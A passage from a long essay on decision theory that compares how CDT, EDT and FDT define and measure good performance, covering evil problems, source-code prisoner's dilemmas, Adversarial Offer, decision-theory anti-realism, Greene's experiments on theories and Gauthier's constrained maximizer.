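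Suppose we tell the UDT agent and her simulated copy how much the CDT agent gets. If we say $1,001,000, she infers that anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, so she and the copy take both. Box B is then empty, which makes our statement false. If we say $1,000, she can still work out that one-boxing would get her $1,000,000, so she and the copy take one box. Box B is then full and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, so our statement is false again. Nothing we could say about the CDT agent's winnings would be true once she had heard it, and the theorem still holds only because it doesn't cover this case.

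The example also shows that a rival can win without computing more. In the envelope problem, the winning rival computes nothing, because he always takes the envelope on the same side. A defender might fairly reply that we did the computing when we chose which side to give him. But more computing wouldn't help a follower of T, because the payer's forecast is about her theory. She may know exactly what T recommends, and so which envelope contains the $2. If T then told her to take that envelope, T's answer would be different, and the $2 would be in the other one.

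### Whether evil problems should count as fair

One could defend the possibility of an optimal theory by calling evil problems unfair. They do seem to single out followers of T, since the payer has to know what T is before he can fill the envelopes. A comment below *Problematic Problems for TDT* adds that TDT agents don't really face the same problem as everyone else. A CDT agent knows that she isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT agent doesn't. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory she follows, and she can't get it by choosing differently.

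If a predictor hates the followers of theory Q and always leaves box B empty for them, they get less than other people who make the same choice. This never happens in an evil problem, where someone who has never heard of T but takes the same envelope as T's followers gets the same $1. The problem's rule mentions T, but the payoff doesn't depend on whether the agent follows T.

Suppose T's answer is "left". The payer's instructions then amount to "$1 for left, $2 for right", which we could write on a card without mentioning any theory. Given only the card, any sensible theory, including T, would go right. So T does well with the card and badly with the original instructions, although the payoffs are exactly the same. T goes wrong because of how the original instructions *describe* those payoffs. We could exclude such descriptions, but extensionality restricts only the payoffs, so we would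 need a new restriction on how a problem may describe where its payoffs come from.

The problem is also hard to call unfair by Greene's test. The payer refers to a theory, but he would fill the envelopes the same way for an agent who used a different theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy was to have the payer use a copy of the rival when the rival plays. In the envelope problem, every player then matches her own copy and gets $1. The boxes problem becomes the ordinary Newcomb problem, where TDT agents end up far richer than CDT agents, but two-boxers can again complain that the agents don't face the same payoffs.

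This reflects a disagreement about what it means to say that T could have done better. If we replace a follower of T with a different agent, that agent gets $2. If we instead suppose that *T* had given the other answer, the payer would have put the $2 in the other envelope, and T's follower would still have got $1. By this second standard, T makes no mistake in its own evil problem. Fallenstein's impossibility theorem uses the first standard. It shows that every theory does worse than some other agent in some fair problem, which is weaker than showing that every theory sometimes makes the wrong choice.

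So it seems best to count evil problems as fair, and to conclude that no theory could be optimal on every fair problem. A critic of TDT shouldn't treat this as a strong objection, because her own theory has an evil problem too.

Evil problems also arise in ordinary situations. Suppose nearly all the drivers in a town use the same navigation app, which sends them all down whichever of two roads it predicts will be faster. That road fills up, and the few drivers without the app get home sooner on the other one. Drivers on the same road are delayed equally, whether or not they use the app. The app could do better by dividing its users at random between the two roads. Whether an evil problem matters for a procedure depends on how many other people use the procedure and who is watching them.

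### Programs that read each other's code

Fallenstein's theorems are about one agent facing a problem. With two agents, each is part of the other's problem. The most studied case is the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

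A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a program that differs from it by a single comment. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use provability logic to build programs that can cooperate with each other without having identical code, which makes the cooperation *robust*. The programs are also *unexploitable*, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

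One example is a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is unexploitable because PA never proves that a defector will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different styles. If PA proved that both cooperate, each program would have the proof it needs, so both would cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, and so they do.

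An unexploitable program can still earn less than it could have, however. The same program also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, and gets $2 when it could have had $3. The envelope argument shows that no program can be unexploitable and also earn as much as possible against every opponent. Given any program T, imagine an opponent that runs whatever program it faces, and cooperates if and only if that program does something different from what T would do against it.

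| What T does against this opponent | T gets | A program that does the opposite gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $0 | $3 |
| Defects | $1 | $2 |

T gets at most $1, while a program that always makes the other choice gets at least $2. The opponent responds only to what a program does in this game, so the game is fair to T.

Other opponents base their move on what a program would do in other games. Suppose one opponent cooperates only with programs that would defect against an unconditional cooperator, and another cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with one. No program can win the cooperation of both. Yudkowsky and Soares would not count these games as fair, because the payoff depends on behaviour outside the dilemma at hand. But a program that reads its opponent's code can work out what that opponent would do in any game, and it would be odd to assume that it will ignore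 most of this information. We therefore can't call a program the best one for the open-source prisoner's dilemma without saying which opponents it is likely to meet.

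## How each decision theory defines the best answer

We can record what each theory's followers earn, but to say that a follower chose well, we also need to know what she would have earned by choosing differently.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why it is difficult to score an agent's options when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The agent will take exactly one of its options. To score the others, we have to imagine worlds in which the program does something it doesn't actually do, and decide what else would be different there. Soares and Fallenstein think nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how to do this, and they treat the main decision theories as rival attempts at one.

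EDT doesn't define a value for an option that the agent is certain not to take. Adding a little uncertainty makes the value defined, but not always sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent who is almost certain to take the worse of two options, and who will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit her circuits. Suppose the better option pays $110, the worse one pays $100, and repairing the damage costs $50. If she takes the better option, she has been hit, so its EDT value is only $60 and EDT ranks the worse option higher.

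A CDT agent avoids this mistake, because when she intervenes on her act, taking the better option no longer implies damage. But intervening requires a model that treats her act as a single variable, when in fact many transistors or neurons produce it. If some choices take more computation than others and the agent might overheat, a model that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the overheating.

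An FDT agent considers different outputs of her decision function, but FDT's defenders still lack a general account of what else would change with the output. Levinstein and Soares add in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full statement of the theory must explain when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to change together.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses one diagram of Newcomb's problem to describe all three theories. Besides the usual variables, such as the agent's choice and the contents of the box, the diagram has variables for the mechanisms that determine them, such as the rule by which the agent decides. EDT conditions on the choice, CDT intervenes on the choice, and FDT intervenes on the rule. People could therefore agree on every arrow in the diagram and on how much money each kind of agent will earn, but still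 disagree about what to compare those earnings with.

### Each theory scored by each measure

In the post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld says there is no agreed way to tell whether one decision theory does better than another, even on a single problem. He says finding such a measure is probably as hard as finding the right decision theory, and he calls the search "decision theory-complete", adapting a term from computer science.

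His reason is that we can easily turn plausible measures into plausible theories and back again. We can turn a way of scoring options into a theory by telling people to take the option with the highest score, and if a theory already ranks options by a number, we can use that number as the score. So anyone who defends EDT by saying that its followers choose the options with the highest conditional expected value is only restating EDT.

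Having someone else score the agent's choice doesn't settle which answer is best. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent who wants the highest possible score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action, he needs a decision theory to calculate it, and that theory may differ from the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who hasn't looked in the box will score two-boxing higher if he calculates expected value causally, and one-boxing higher if he calculates it evidentially.

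The table shows each agent's shortfall, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option she takes, both by the measure in that row. The stakes are the same as before. In the smoking lesion case we assume that the EDT agent can't feel the desire to smoke, since otherwise she might smoke too.

| Measure | Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
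| CDT's | Newcomb's problem | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT's | Smoking lesion | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| EDT's | Newcomb's problem | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| EDT's | Smoking lesion | $979,000 | $0 | $979,000 |
| FDT's | Newcomb's problem | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FDT's | Smoking lesion | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

The $979,000 is the difference between $990,000 and $11,000. The $1,000 is either the money in box A or the value of the pleasure of smoking. Under CDT, smoking is the better choice whatever the agent believes about the lesion. Cavalcanti shows this for a similar case with a gene in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009).

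Each theory's followers score a perfect zero by their own theory's measure, and no one else does so on both problems. These zeros don't depend on the details of the problems. An agent who always takes the option with the highest FDT value, for example, can't fall short by FDT's measure, so the fact that FDT agents do best by it is no evidence for FDT.

The other cells are more informative. Over the two problems together, FDT agents are $1,000 short by CDT's measure, and EDT agents are $2,000 short. By EDT's measure, FDT agents are $979,000 short and CDT agents are $1,958,000 short. FDT therefore comes second by both of its rivals' measures, which might be a reason to choose it for someone undecided between CDT and EDT. But this ranking depends on which problems we include. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent leaves behind $1,000 that she can see, so she is $1,000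 short by both rival measures, while CDT and EDT agents are not short by either. If we add enough transparent problems to the list, FDT comes last by both measures.

Perhaps one of the measures is more natural than the others. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* mentions an argument of this kind for EDT. The EDT value of an act is how desirable the act is, all things considered. Defenders of CDT therefore have to hold that rational people sometimes choose a less desirable act when a more desirable one is available, which sounds odd. But "desirable" here means that the agent would be glad to learn she had done it. A two-boxer will agree that she'd be gladder to learn she had taken one box, but say that she isn't choosing what to learn.

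Restricting the comparison to fair problems doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "depend" when they require the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If they mean evidential dependence, EDT agents will often outperform FDT agents. If they mean the sort of dependence that FDT uses, a causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent doesn't control. The formal condition, extensionality, is stated without the word "depends", but it doesn't settle what somebody who behaved differently could have received.

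### Playing against a copy

FDT's defenders often cite a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a perfect copy of the agent. As in the game between programs, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. The copies can't communicate, and each knows that the other is identical.

A CDT agent assigns a probability *p* to her copy cooperating and uses the same *p* for both of her options. She calculates that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by $1 whatever *p* is, so both copies defect and get $1 each. An FDT agent calculates that she gets $2 if the function she shares with her copy outputs "cooperate" and $1 if it outputs "defect". Both copies therefore cooperate and get $2 each.

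Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating even if the other player isn't a perfect copy and will make the same choice as the agent only 90% of the time. If we assume a 90% chance of a match whichever option the agent picks, cooperating is worth 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 and defecting is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.20. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

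Even when we can count the dollars, we still need to decide how to measure performance. Comparing a pair of FDT agents with a pair of CDT agents changes both players, and a causal decision theorist will want to change only one. The FDT agent earned $2 against a cooperator but could have had $3 by defecting, so she gave up a dollar. The CDT agent earned $1 against a defector and would have got nothing by cooperating, so she gained a dollar.

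One critic on an online forum argues that FDT wins this contest only because its followers have a different idea of what an agent is. They think of the agent as an algorithm, so anyone running the same algorithm counts as the same agent for the purposes of the decision. He compares this with an invented *genetic decision theory*, on which a person is her genes. Identical twins who followed it would each reason that they were one agent, so they would cooperate and end up richer than twins who followed CDT. Nobody would conclude from this that people are their genes, and the critic thinks the extra dollar FDT's followers earn is no better evidence that people are algorithms.

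The obvious reply is that the genetic theory is false. Twins with the same genes often make different choices, whereas two copies of a deterministic program in the same situation can't. If a genetic decision theorist meets a twin who follows CDT, she cooperates, the twin defects, and she gets nothing. The critic agrees, but thinks anyone who replies this way concedes his point, because they are judging the two accounts by the accuracy of their predictions about the other player rather than by how much their followers earn. Judged by accuracy, the CDT agent has made no mistake. She can correctly expect that her copy will do whatever she does and that she will leave with $1, without thinking that she controls the copy's choice.

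Another suggestion in the same discussion was to run a tournament that places followers of every theory in a simulated world full of copies, predictors and stranded hitchhikers, and see who ends up richest. The result would depend on how often each situation came up. Even if everyone agreed on the frequencies, a causal decision theorist could say that the winners were lucky that most of their opponents were cooperators.

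The critic also objects to comparing theories that differ in several ways at once. FDT and EDT differ in how they represent the agent, in whether they use interventions or conditional probabilities, and in whether they take account of what she has observed. In the smoking lesion case, an agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm but uses conditional probabilities could reason that if she smokes because her decision theory told her to, her smoking is not evidence of a lesion. She would then smoke, as an FDT agent does. So interventions may not explain why FDT does better than ordinary EDT in that case. To find out which feature makes the difference, we would have to change one at a time.

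But he goes too far in concluding that CDT and FDT agents don't face the same problem. Both describe the same two programs and payoffs, and both make the same prediction about how the game will end. They disagree about the alternatives. Soares and Fallenstein compare two cases. If we can alter one program after the copying but before it acts, we should make it defect, because it may then get $3 instead of $2. If we write the program before the copying, we should make it cooperate, because both copies will then get $2 instead of $1. A causal decision theorist can accept both answers. The dispute is about which of these changes resembles an agent making up her mind. We can't settle that by comparing payoffs, because an agent who makes up her mind doesn't alter any program.

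### Looking for problems on which everyone agrees

Problems on which all the measures agree can't distinguish the theories, because if every measure ranks the same option first, the theories all recommend it. Such problems can only rule out theories that nobody was defending, such as choosing alphabetically. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, similarly argues that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories give the same advice in them.

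In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares instead look for problems that seem to them "uncontroversially fatal" to both CDT and EDT. They need people to agree on the right answer in a case where the theories' own measures give different answers. Such agreement would be good evidence, but it would come from people's shared judgement about the case rather than from anyone's winnings.

Such agreement is also rarer than one might hope. In *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, Oesterheld (2017) remarks that each side finds its own solution to Newcomb's problem obvious. The same is true of the game against a copy. Many decision theorists, including Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, think it rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself, while FDT's defenders think this is the case where cooperating is most clearly right.

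### Comparing what the agent expects with what she gets

We could also judge each theory by whether its followers get what they expect. If they expect to make money and regularly lose it, something seems to be wrong with the theory, whichever measure we prefer. Newcomb's problem doesn't reveal this fault in any of the theories. For example, a CDT agent who knows how she chooses expects about $11,000 and gets about that much.

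Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a problem they call *Adversarial Offer*. A seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. They both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. He cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing.

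Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He would do better to keep his dollar, as EDT agents do.

A CDT buyer treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box is full. His probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them must be 50% or more. He calculates that buying the box with that probability is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while declining gets him nothing. So he buys it, but he loses 25 cents on average. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

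Self-knowledge doesn't help the buyer. If he notices that he is about to buy the left box, he will infer that it is probably empty and the right box is probably full, so he will want the right one. If he then notices that he is about to buy the right box, he will want to switch back. At every stage, one of the boxes looks worth at least $1.50 to him.

A CDT agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is in the box also overestimates her winnings in Newcomb's problem, but the error doesn't affect her choice because it raises the estimated value of both options by the same amount. In Adversarial Offer, the buyer gets nothing if he declines, whatever the seller predicted, so overestimating the boxes' value leads him to make a purchase he could have avoided.

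This comparison is still not quite neutral. The EDT value of an act is the average return to people who do it with the same evidence, so an EDT agent with accurate beliefs will always get on average what she expected and can't fail the test. She can still waste money, like Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner, who pays a dollar that buys him nothing. A causal decision theorist can also insist that people who decline are making a mistake. Given that someone declines, each box has at least a 75% chance of being full, so by CDT's measure he passes up a purchase worth at least $1.25.

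Oesterheld and Conitzer recognize part of this problem. The two sides disagree about what "expected" means, so a certain loss would be more convincing than an expected one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer faces Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit in advance to a choice on Tuesday.

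On Monday the CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. He can't make that choice yet, so he treats it like any other event and expects to lose 25 cents. He pays 20 cents to avoid that loss. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss.

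An agent who followed EDT on Monday and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents, so the mistake, if there is one, is Tuesday's purchase. In an informal note, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit CDT agents more generally, when the value they expect an act to cause differs from the value they expect conditional on doing it.

### What a causal decision theorist can say

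The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, so it is hard to defend CDT by denying that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough. The buyer takes one of two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents (0.5 × $2.10 − $1) but loses about 5 cents on average (0.45 × $2.10 − $1). In general, if the seller is right with probability ½ + ε, any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) has the same effect. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

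A buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a fair coin, but CDT doesn't require him to. He will never strictly prefer tossing the coin to taking whichever box looks better, and if the boxes look equally good, he may just as well choose by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order. If the seller can see him toss the coin, she can empty both boxes when he does. Tossing then *causes* him to lose about a dollar, so no CDT agent will do it, and he remains as predictable as before.

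Some causal decision theorists add a condition called *ratifiability*, which requires that an option still look best, by CDT's measure, once the agent is sure she will take it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Adversarial Offer, no option is ratifiable if the agent can't randomize, because an agent who is sure she will buy one box prefers the other, and an agent who is sure she will decline prefers to buy. If she can use a coin that the seller can neither predict nor detect, choosing between the boxes with equal probability is ratifiable and makes money on average. But a theory that assumes agents can always randomize this way doesn't help those who can't.

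A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) might instead say that Adversarial Offer is irrelevant because it tests CDT under conditions the theory was not meant for. This reply would be awkward, because Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

One defence of CDT against the Dutch book is that its inconsistency between Monday and Tuesday should be excused, as similar inconsistencies are. Few people count it against CDT that its followers would bind themselves to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examined them but two-box afterwards, because the examination ends their causal influence over the box. EDT agents are similarly inconsistent about transparent boxes, and they can cite seeing the money as the reason. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction is already fixed on Monday,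 and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. The only change is that Tuesday's choice has become the one he is making now. By this standard, Wells's EDT agent, who pays $2,000 not to see a light, has an excuse that the buyer lacks, because the light would have given her new information.

We could revise CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows whatever plan he would have bound himself to on Monday. Whatever the boxes contain, buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents, so he turns down Monday's offer and avoids the certain loss. The revision makes no difference to the original problem, which has only one decision, and he still loses 25 cents. The revision also has strange consequences. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have chosen on Thursday, she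 takes one box, but only because she had a decision to make about a peppermint before the scan.

The most promising revision drops the assumption that the buyer has exact probabilities. He considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the left box is probably empty and one on which the right box is, and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Both purchases look bad, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set.

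Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. It makes orthodox CDT look bad, because the buyer could have kept his money and later judges that he overpaid. It gives much less support to one-boxing, because an agent with inexact probabilities can refuse the seller's boxes and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Is there a fact about which theory is best?

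If every measure comes from a theory, perhaps there is no fact about which theory is best. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* defends this view, claiming that arguing about decision theories is more like arguing about the best programming language than about the chemical structure of benzene.

The post lists eight things that "this theory is better than that one" could mean, and they favor different theories. One is that an agent would do better by following the theory if a miracle overrode her programming at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, the miracle would break the link between her choice and the prediction, so two-boxing would be better, as CDT recommends. Another is that actual agents who tend to choose as the theory recommends do better. This favors EDT, because one-boxers are richer. If the miracle instead happened when the agent acquired her programming, she should come out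 as a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor would respond to the programming. We could also ask which theory it is most beneficial to believe, which agents a programmer should write, or which theory it is most beneficial for a programmer to believe, and a demon who punishes believers could change any of these answers. The post argues that once we have picked a question, there is nothing left to dispute.

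Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoners are a counterexample to the post's assumption that EDT wins, more or less by definition, on the question about actual agents. EDT wins in their case only if we average over red lights rather than prisoners. So even this question must be made more precise before it has an answer, which if anything helps the anti-realist.

To show that ordinary intuitions about choice can mislead us, the post describes someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. *Floating decision theory* tells her to float gently to the ground. Floating would be much better than falling, but we don't admire the theory for recommending it, because she can't float. The post claims that Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor is reliable enough, the agent physically can't take a different number of boxes than he predicted, yet we are supposed to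 treat her choice as free.

One comment below the post replies that a decision theory is a guide to choosing among the options people have, and doesn't determine what those options are. If floating were an option, it would be the one to take. The cases also differ in that nobody who falls off a building floats, whereas some people take one box and others take two. Every deterministic agent faces the problem of the unchosen option, even when she is choosing between tea and coffee, and we can still give her advice.

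Another commenter disputes the comparison with programming languages. Before modern chemistry, cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each classified materials in a way that suited their own purposes, and it might have seemed that no scheme was best. Then chemists found one far better than all of these. The commenter thinks decision theory has already made advances of this kind, with probability and utility theory, and expects more. A third commenter replies that this makes sense only if we are looking for a tool. People who ask whether it is rational to take one box don't seem to be asking which abstraction is most useful.

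That answer suggests that the anti-realist leaves out the decision itself. Someone standing in front of the boxes may know the answers to all eight questions, including that two-boxing would be better after a miracle and that one-boxers are richer, and still have to decide how many boxes to take. An anti-realist will tell her that it depends on what she cares about, but she may care only about money, as we assumed from the start. A realist thinks there is still a right answer for her. The lack of a neutral measure doesn't show that the realist is wrong, because he may prefer a theory for reasons unrelated to its followers' earnings, such as whether its advice is consistent over time.

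## Judging acts or judging the procedures that produce them

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, tells Newcomb's problem as a story about a bank account. On Monday, a rich psychologist whose forecasts are very accurate stops the agent on her way to the bank and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he had forecast whether she would accept it. He had paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse, and nothing if he expected her to accept.

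Greene uses this story to argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to test. In a drug trial, the researcher should obviously vary the drug, but in Newcomb's problem she could vary either the agent's act or the decision theory the agent follows.

If we vary the act, we compare people who accept the bill with people who refuse it and have the same balance, because accepting can't change Friday's deposit. Everyone who accepts is $1,000 richer than her counterpart.

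Suppose instead that we vary the theory. Before Friday we give one group a theory that recommends refusing and another group one that recommends accepting. The first group ends up far richer. The psychologist's forecasts depend on which theory people follow, so holding the forecasts fixed would remove part of the effect we want to measure.

Defenders of EDT can describe an experiment too. They vary the act but hold fixed only the things it gives no information about, so the forecast can vary with the act. This experiment measures a correlation rather than an effect, but Greene thinks that is unlikely to trouble them.

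| What we vary | What we hold fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Two-boxing does better | Two-boxing does better |
| The act | Whatever the act is no evidence about | One-boxing does better | Two-boxing does better |
| The theory | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One-boxing does better | One-boxing does better |

The first and third experiments both measure causal effects, so someone who thinks only causal effects matter can still take one box if she thinks we should be testing theories. Greene thinks the usual debate about how to define expected value distracts from the choice of what to test.

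He tests theories because it seems odd for rationality to be a handicap. Among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we might expect the most rational to do best. He calls theories built on this idea *success-first*, and finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and someone who picks at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads", and they win more often. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule is the rational one, however we arrive at it.

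That example shows that we can find a good rule by looking at results before we have a theory that explains it. It gives less support to one-boxing, because saying "heads" is also a person's best act given what her partner will probably say, so we don't have to choose between testing the rule and testing the act.

### From a story to an experiment

Decision theories base their recommendations on what people believe, but an experiment has to specify the facts. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has only "enormous confidence" in the predictor. That confidence might be misplaced, so it doesn't follow that one-boxers get rich.

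This is why Greene assumes that the agent's probabilities match the real chances. We describe her beliefs in enough detail, including her beliefs about causes, and work out the average result of each act or theory in a situation where those beliefs are true. Greene calls this situation an *idealized experimental resolution*. It requires accurate beliefs, unlimited time to think, and theory-extensional rewards.

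The verdict in the smoking lesion problem depends heavily on the agent's causal beliefs. In Greene's version, the agent, Susan, believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition that causes both smoking and cancer. In the experiment, therefore, some independent process gives the condition to the same percentage of people whichever theory they follow. People who refrain because of their theory miss the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer. So Susan should smoke, whether we test acts or theories.

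If Susan thought her decision theory affected her chance of having the condition, Greene would class the case with Newcomb's problem. We can therefore use the test of theories to distinguish the two problems without appealing to intuition, but only if we know what the agent believes about the causes of the condition. Most versions of the smoking lesion don't mention the effects of following a decision theory, so we have to supply that belief ourselves.

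In other cases, testing theories is easier than testing acts. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting in the predicted city. Death's predictions are nearly always right. When the man leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer, and the reverse happens when he leans towards Damascus. To test the act, we would have to hold Death's location fixed, but the man's beliefs about that location keep changing as he deliberates. Greene suggests there may be no suitable experiment on acts here.

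Testing the theories by experiment is simple. Nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, though if one city is more pleasant, a theory that sends people there does slightly better. Ahmed adds an option to pay $1 to let a coin toss that Death can't predict choose the city. About half the people who pay survive, so we want a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that paying is the best *act*, because travelling to Aleppo seems to have the same effects whether or not a coin sent the man there.

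Greene suspects that no theory does best in every experiment that meets his conditions. He claims that the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in *that* problem. Two theories that lead to the same behaviour in a problem get the same results there, as long as the rewards don't depend on the theory itself, so the experiment can't show which theory is better. It ranks ways of behaving, which is closer to ranking policies than to ranking procedures.

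Abram Demski makes a related point in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy and researchers in the tradition that produced FDT. He says that it makes little sense for an agent to evaluate different algorithms, since she can't change her whole algorithm, but that she does control her policy.

### When the theory is adopted

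Greene starts an experiment on theories at the point when the agent can adopt one, and counts everything that follows from her adopting it. The result then depends on whether she adopts it before or after the forecast.

Suppose that on Thursday, the day before the forecast, a CDT agent can take a pill that will make her refuse the bill on Monday. Taking the pill would cause the psychologist to expect a refusal, so CDT recommends taking it. On Saturday the pill can no longer affect the forecast and would only make her give up $1,000, so CDT recommends against taking it.

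Schwarz, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He uses "commit" to mean that the agent turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. A two-boxer can therefore recommend committing without admitting that one-boxing is ever a rational choice.

It doesn't follow that a CDT agent should turn herself into an EDT or FDT agent. Suppose she can rewrite her decision procedure on Tuesday. One predictor examined her on Monday, another will examine her on Wednesday, and she will face both sets of boxes at the weekend. CDT recommends a procedure that takes both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. By then, the two problems may differ only in the date of her examination. A one-boxer will find this distinction arbitrary, but on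 Tuesday the agent can still influence only the second forecast.

The predictor might make his forecast before the agent's birth, perhaps from her parents' genes. Greene says we would then no longer be testing her decision theory, because nothing she could adopt affects the forecast. We might be testing whatever produced her. That answer is consistent, but it means his causal experiment supports one-boxing only when the forecast comes late enough for the theory she adopts to affect it. People who take one box in the early version still foreseeably end up richer, so someone who accepts the argument from riches in full can't base it on the causal effects of adopting a theory.

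### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Several philosophers have proposed rules meant to capture the benefits of being a certain kind of decision-maker. David Gauthier's rule comes from an old problem about cooperation, which he illustrates with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. But after this harvest the farmer will sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would take work and gain him nothing. She knows this, so she doesn't help him, and each harvests alone.

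In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier concluded that it is self-defeating to choose whatever maximizes one's own utility on each occasion. As Darwall (2022) explains the argument, people who do this are likely to do worse *by their own standard* than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others won't make such agreements with them. Gauthier's *constrained maximizer* keeps these agreements even when breaking them would yield more utility. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Edward McClennen notes that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions and concerns fair cooperative schemes.

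Under the general rule, as Greene states it, an agent should do A now if, at some earlier time, following a plan that involves doing A now would have maximized expected value. In Newcomb's problem, a plan to take one box is best at any time before the forecast, and a plan to take both is best at any time after it. Greene objects that the rule gives no definite answer because it doesn't specify which earlier time counts.

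Gauthier later retreated from this rule because of what it implied about threats. Suppose the two farmers share a lane, and the neighbour plans to stop helping with its upkeep. The farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin if she does. The threat might be his best bet, given how likely it is to work. But if she stops helping anyway, Gauthier's original rule requires him to let a lane he needs go to ruin.

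In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that a farmer whose threat has failed has learned that making it was a mistake. Gauthier's new rule is to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. The farmer who received help with his harvest passes this test when he returns the help, since he ends up better off than if he had harvested alone. Someone who carries out a failed threat normally does not pass. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who committed herself to one-boxing before the forecast should keep the commitment, because she can expect far more than if she had never made it.

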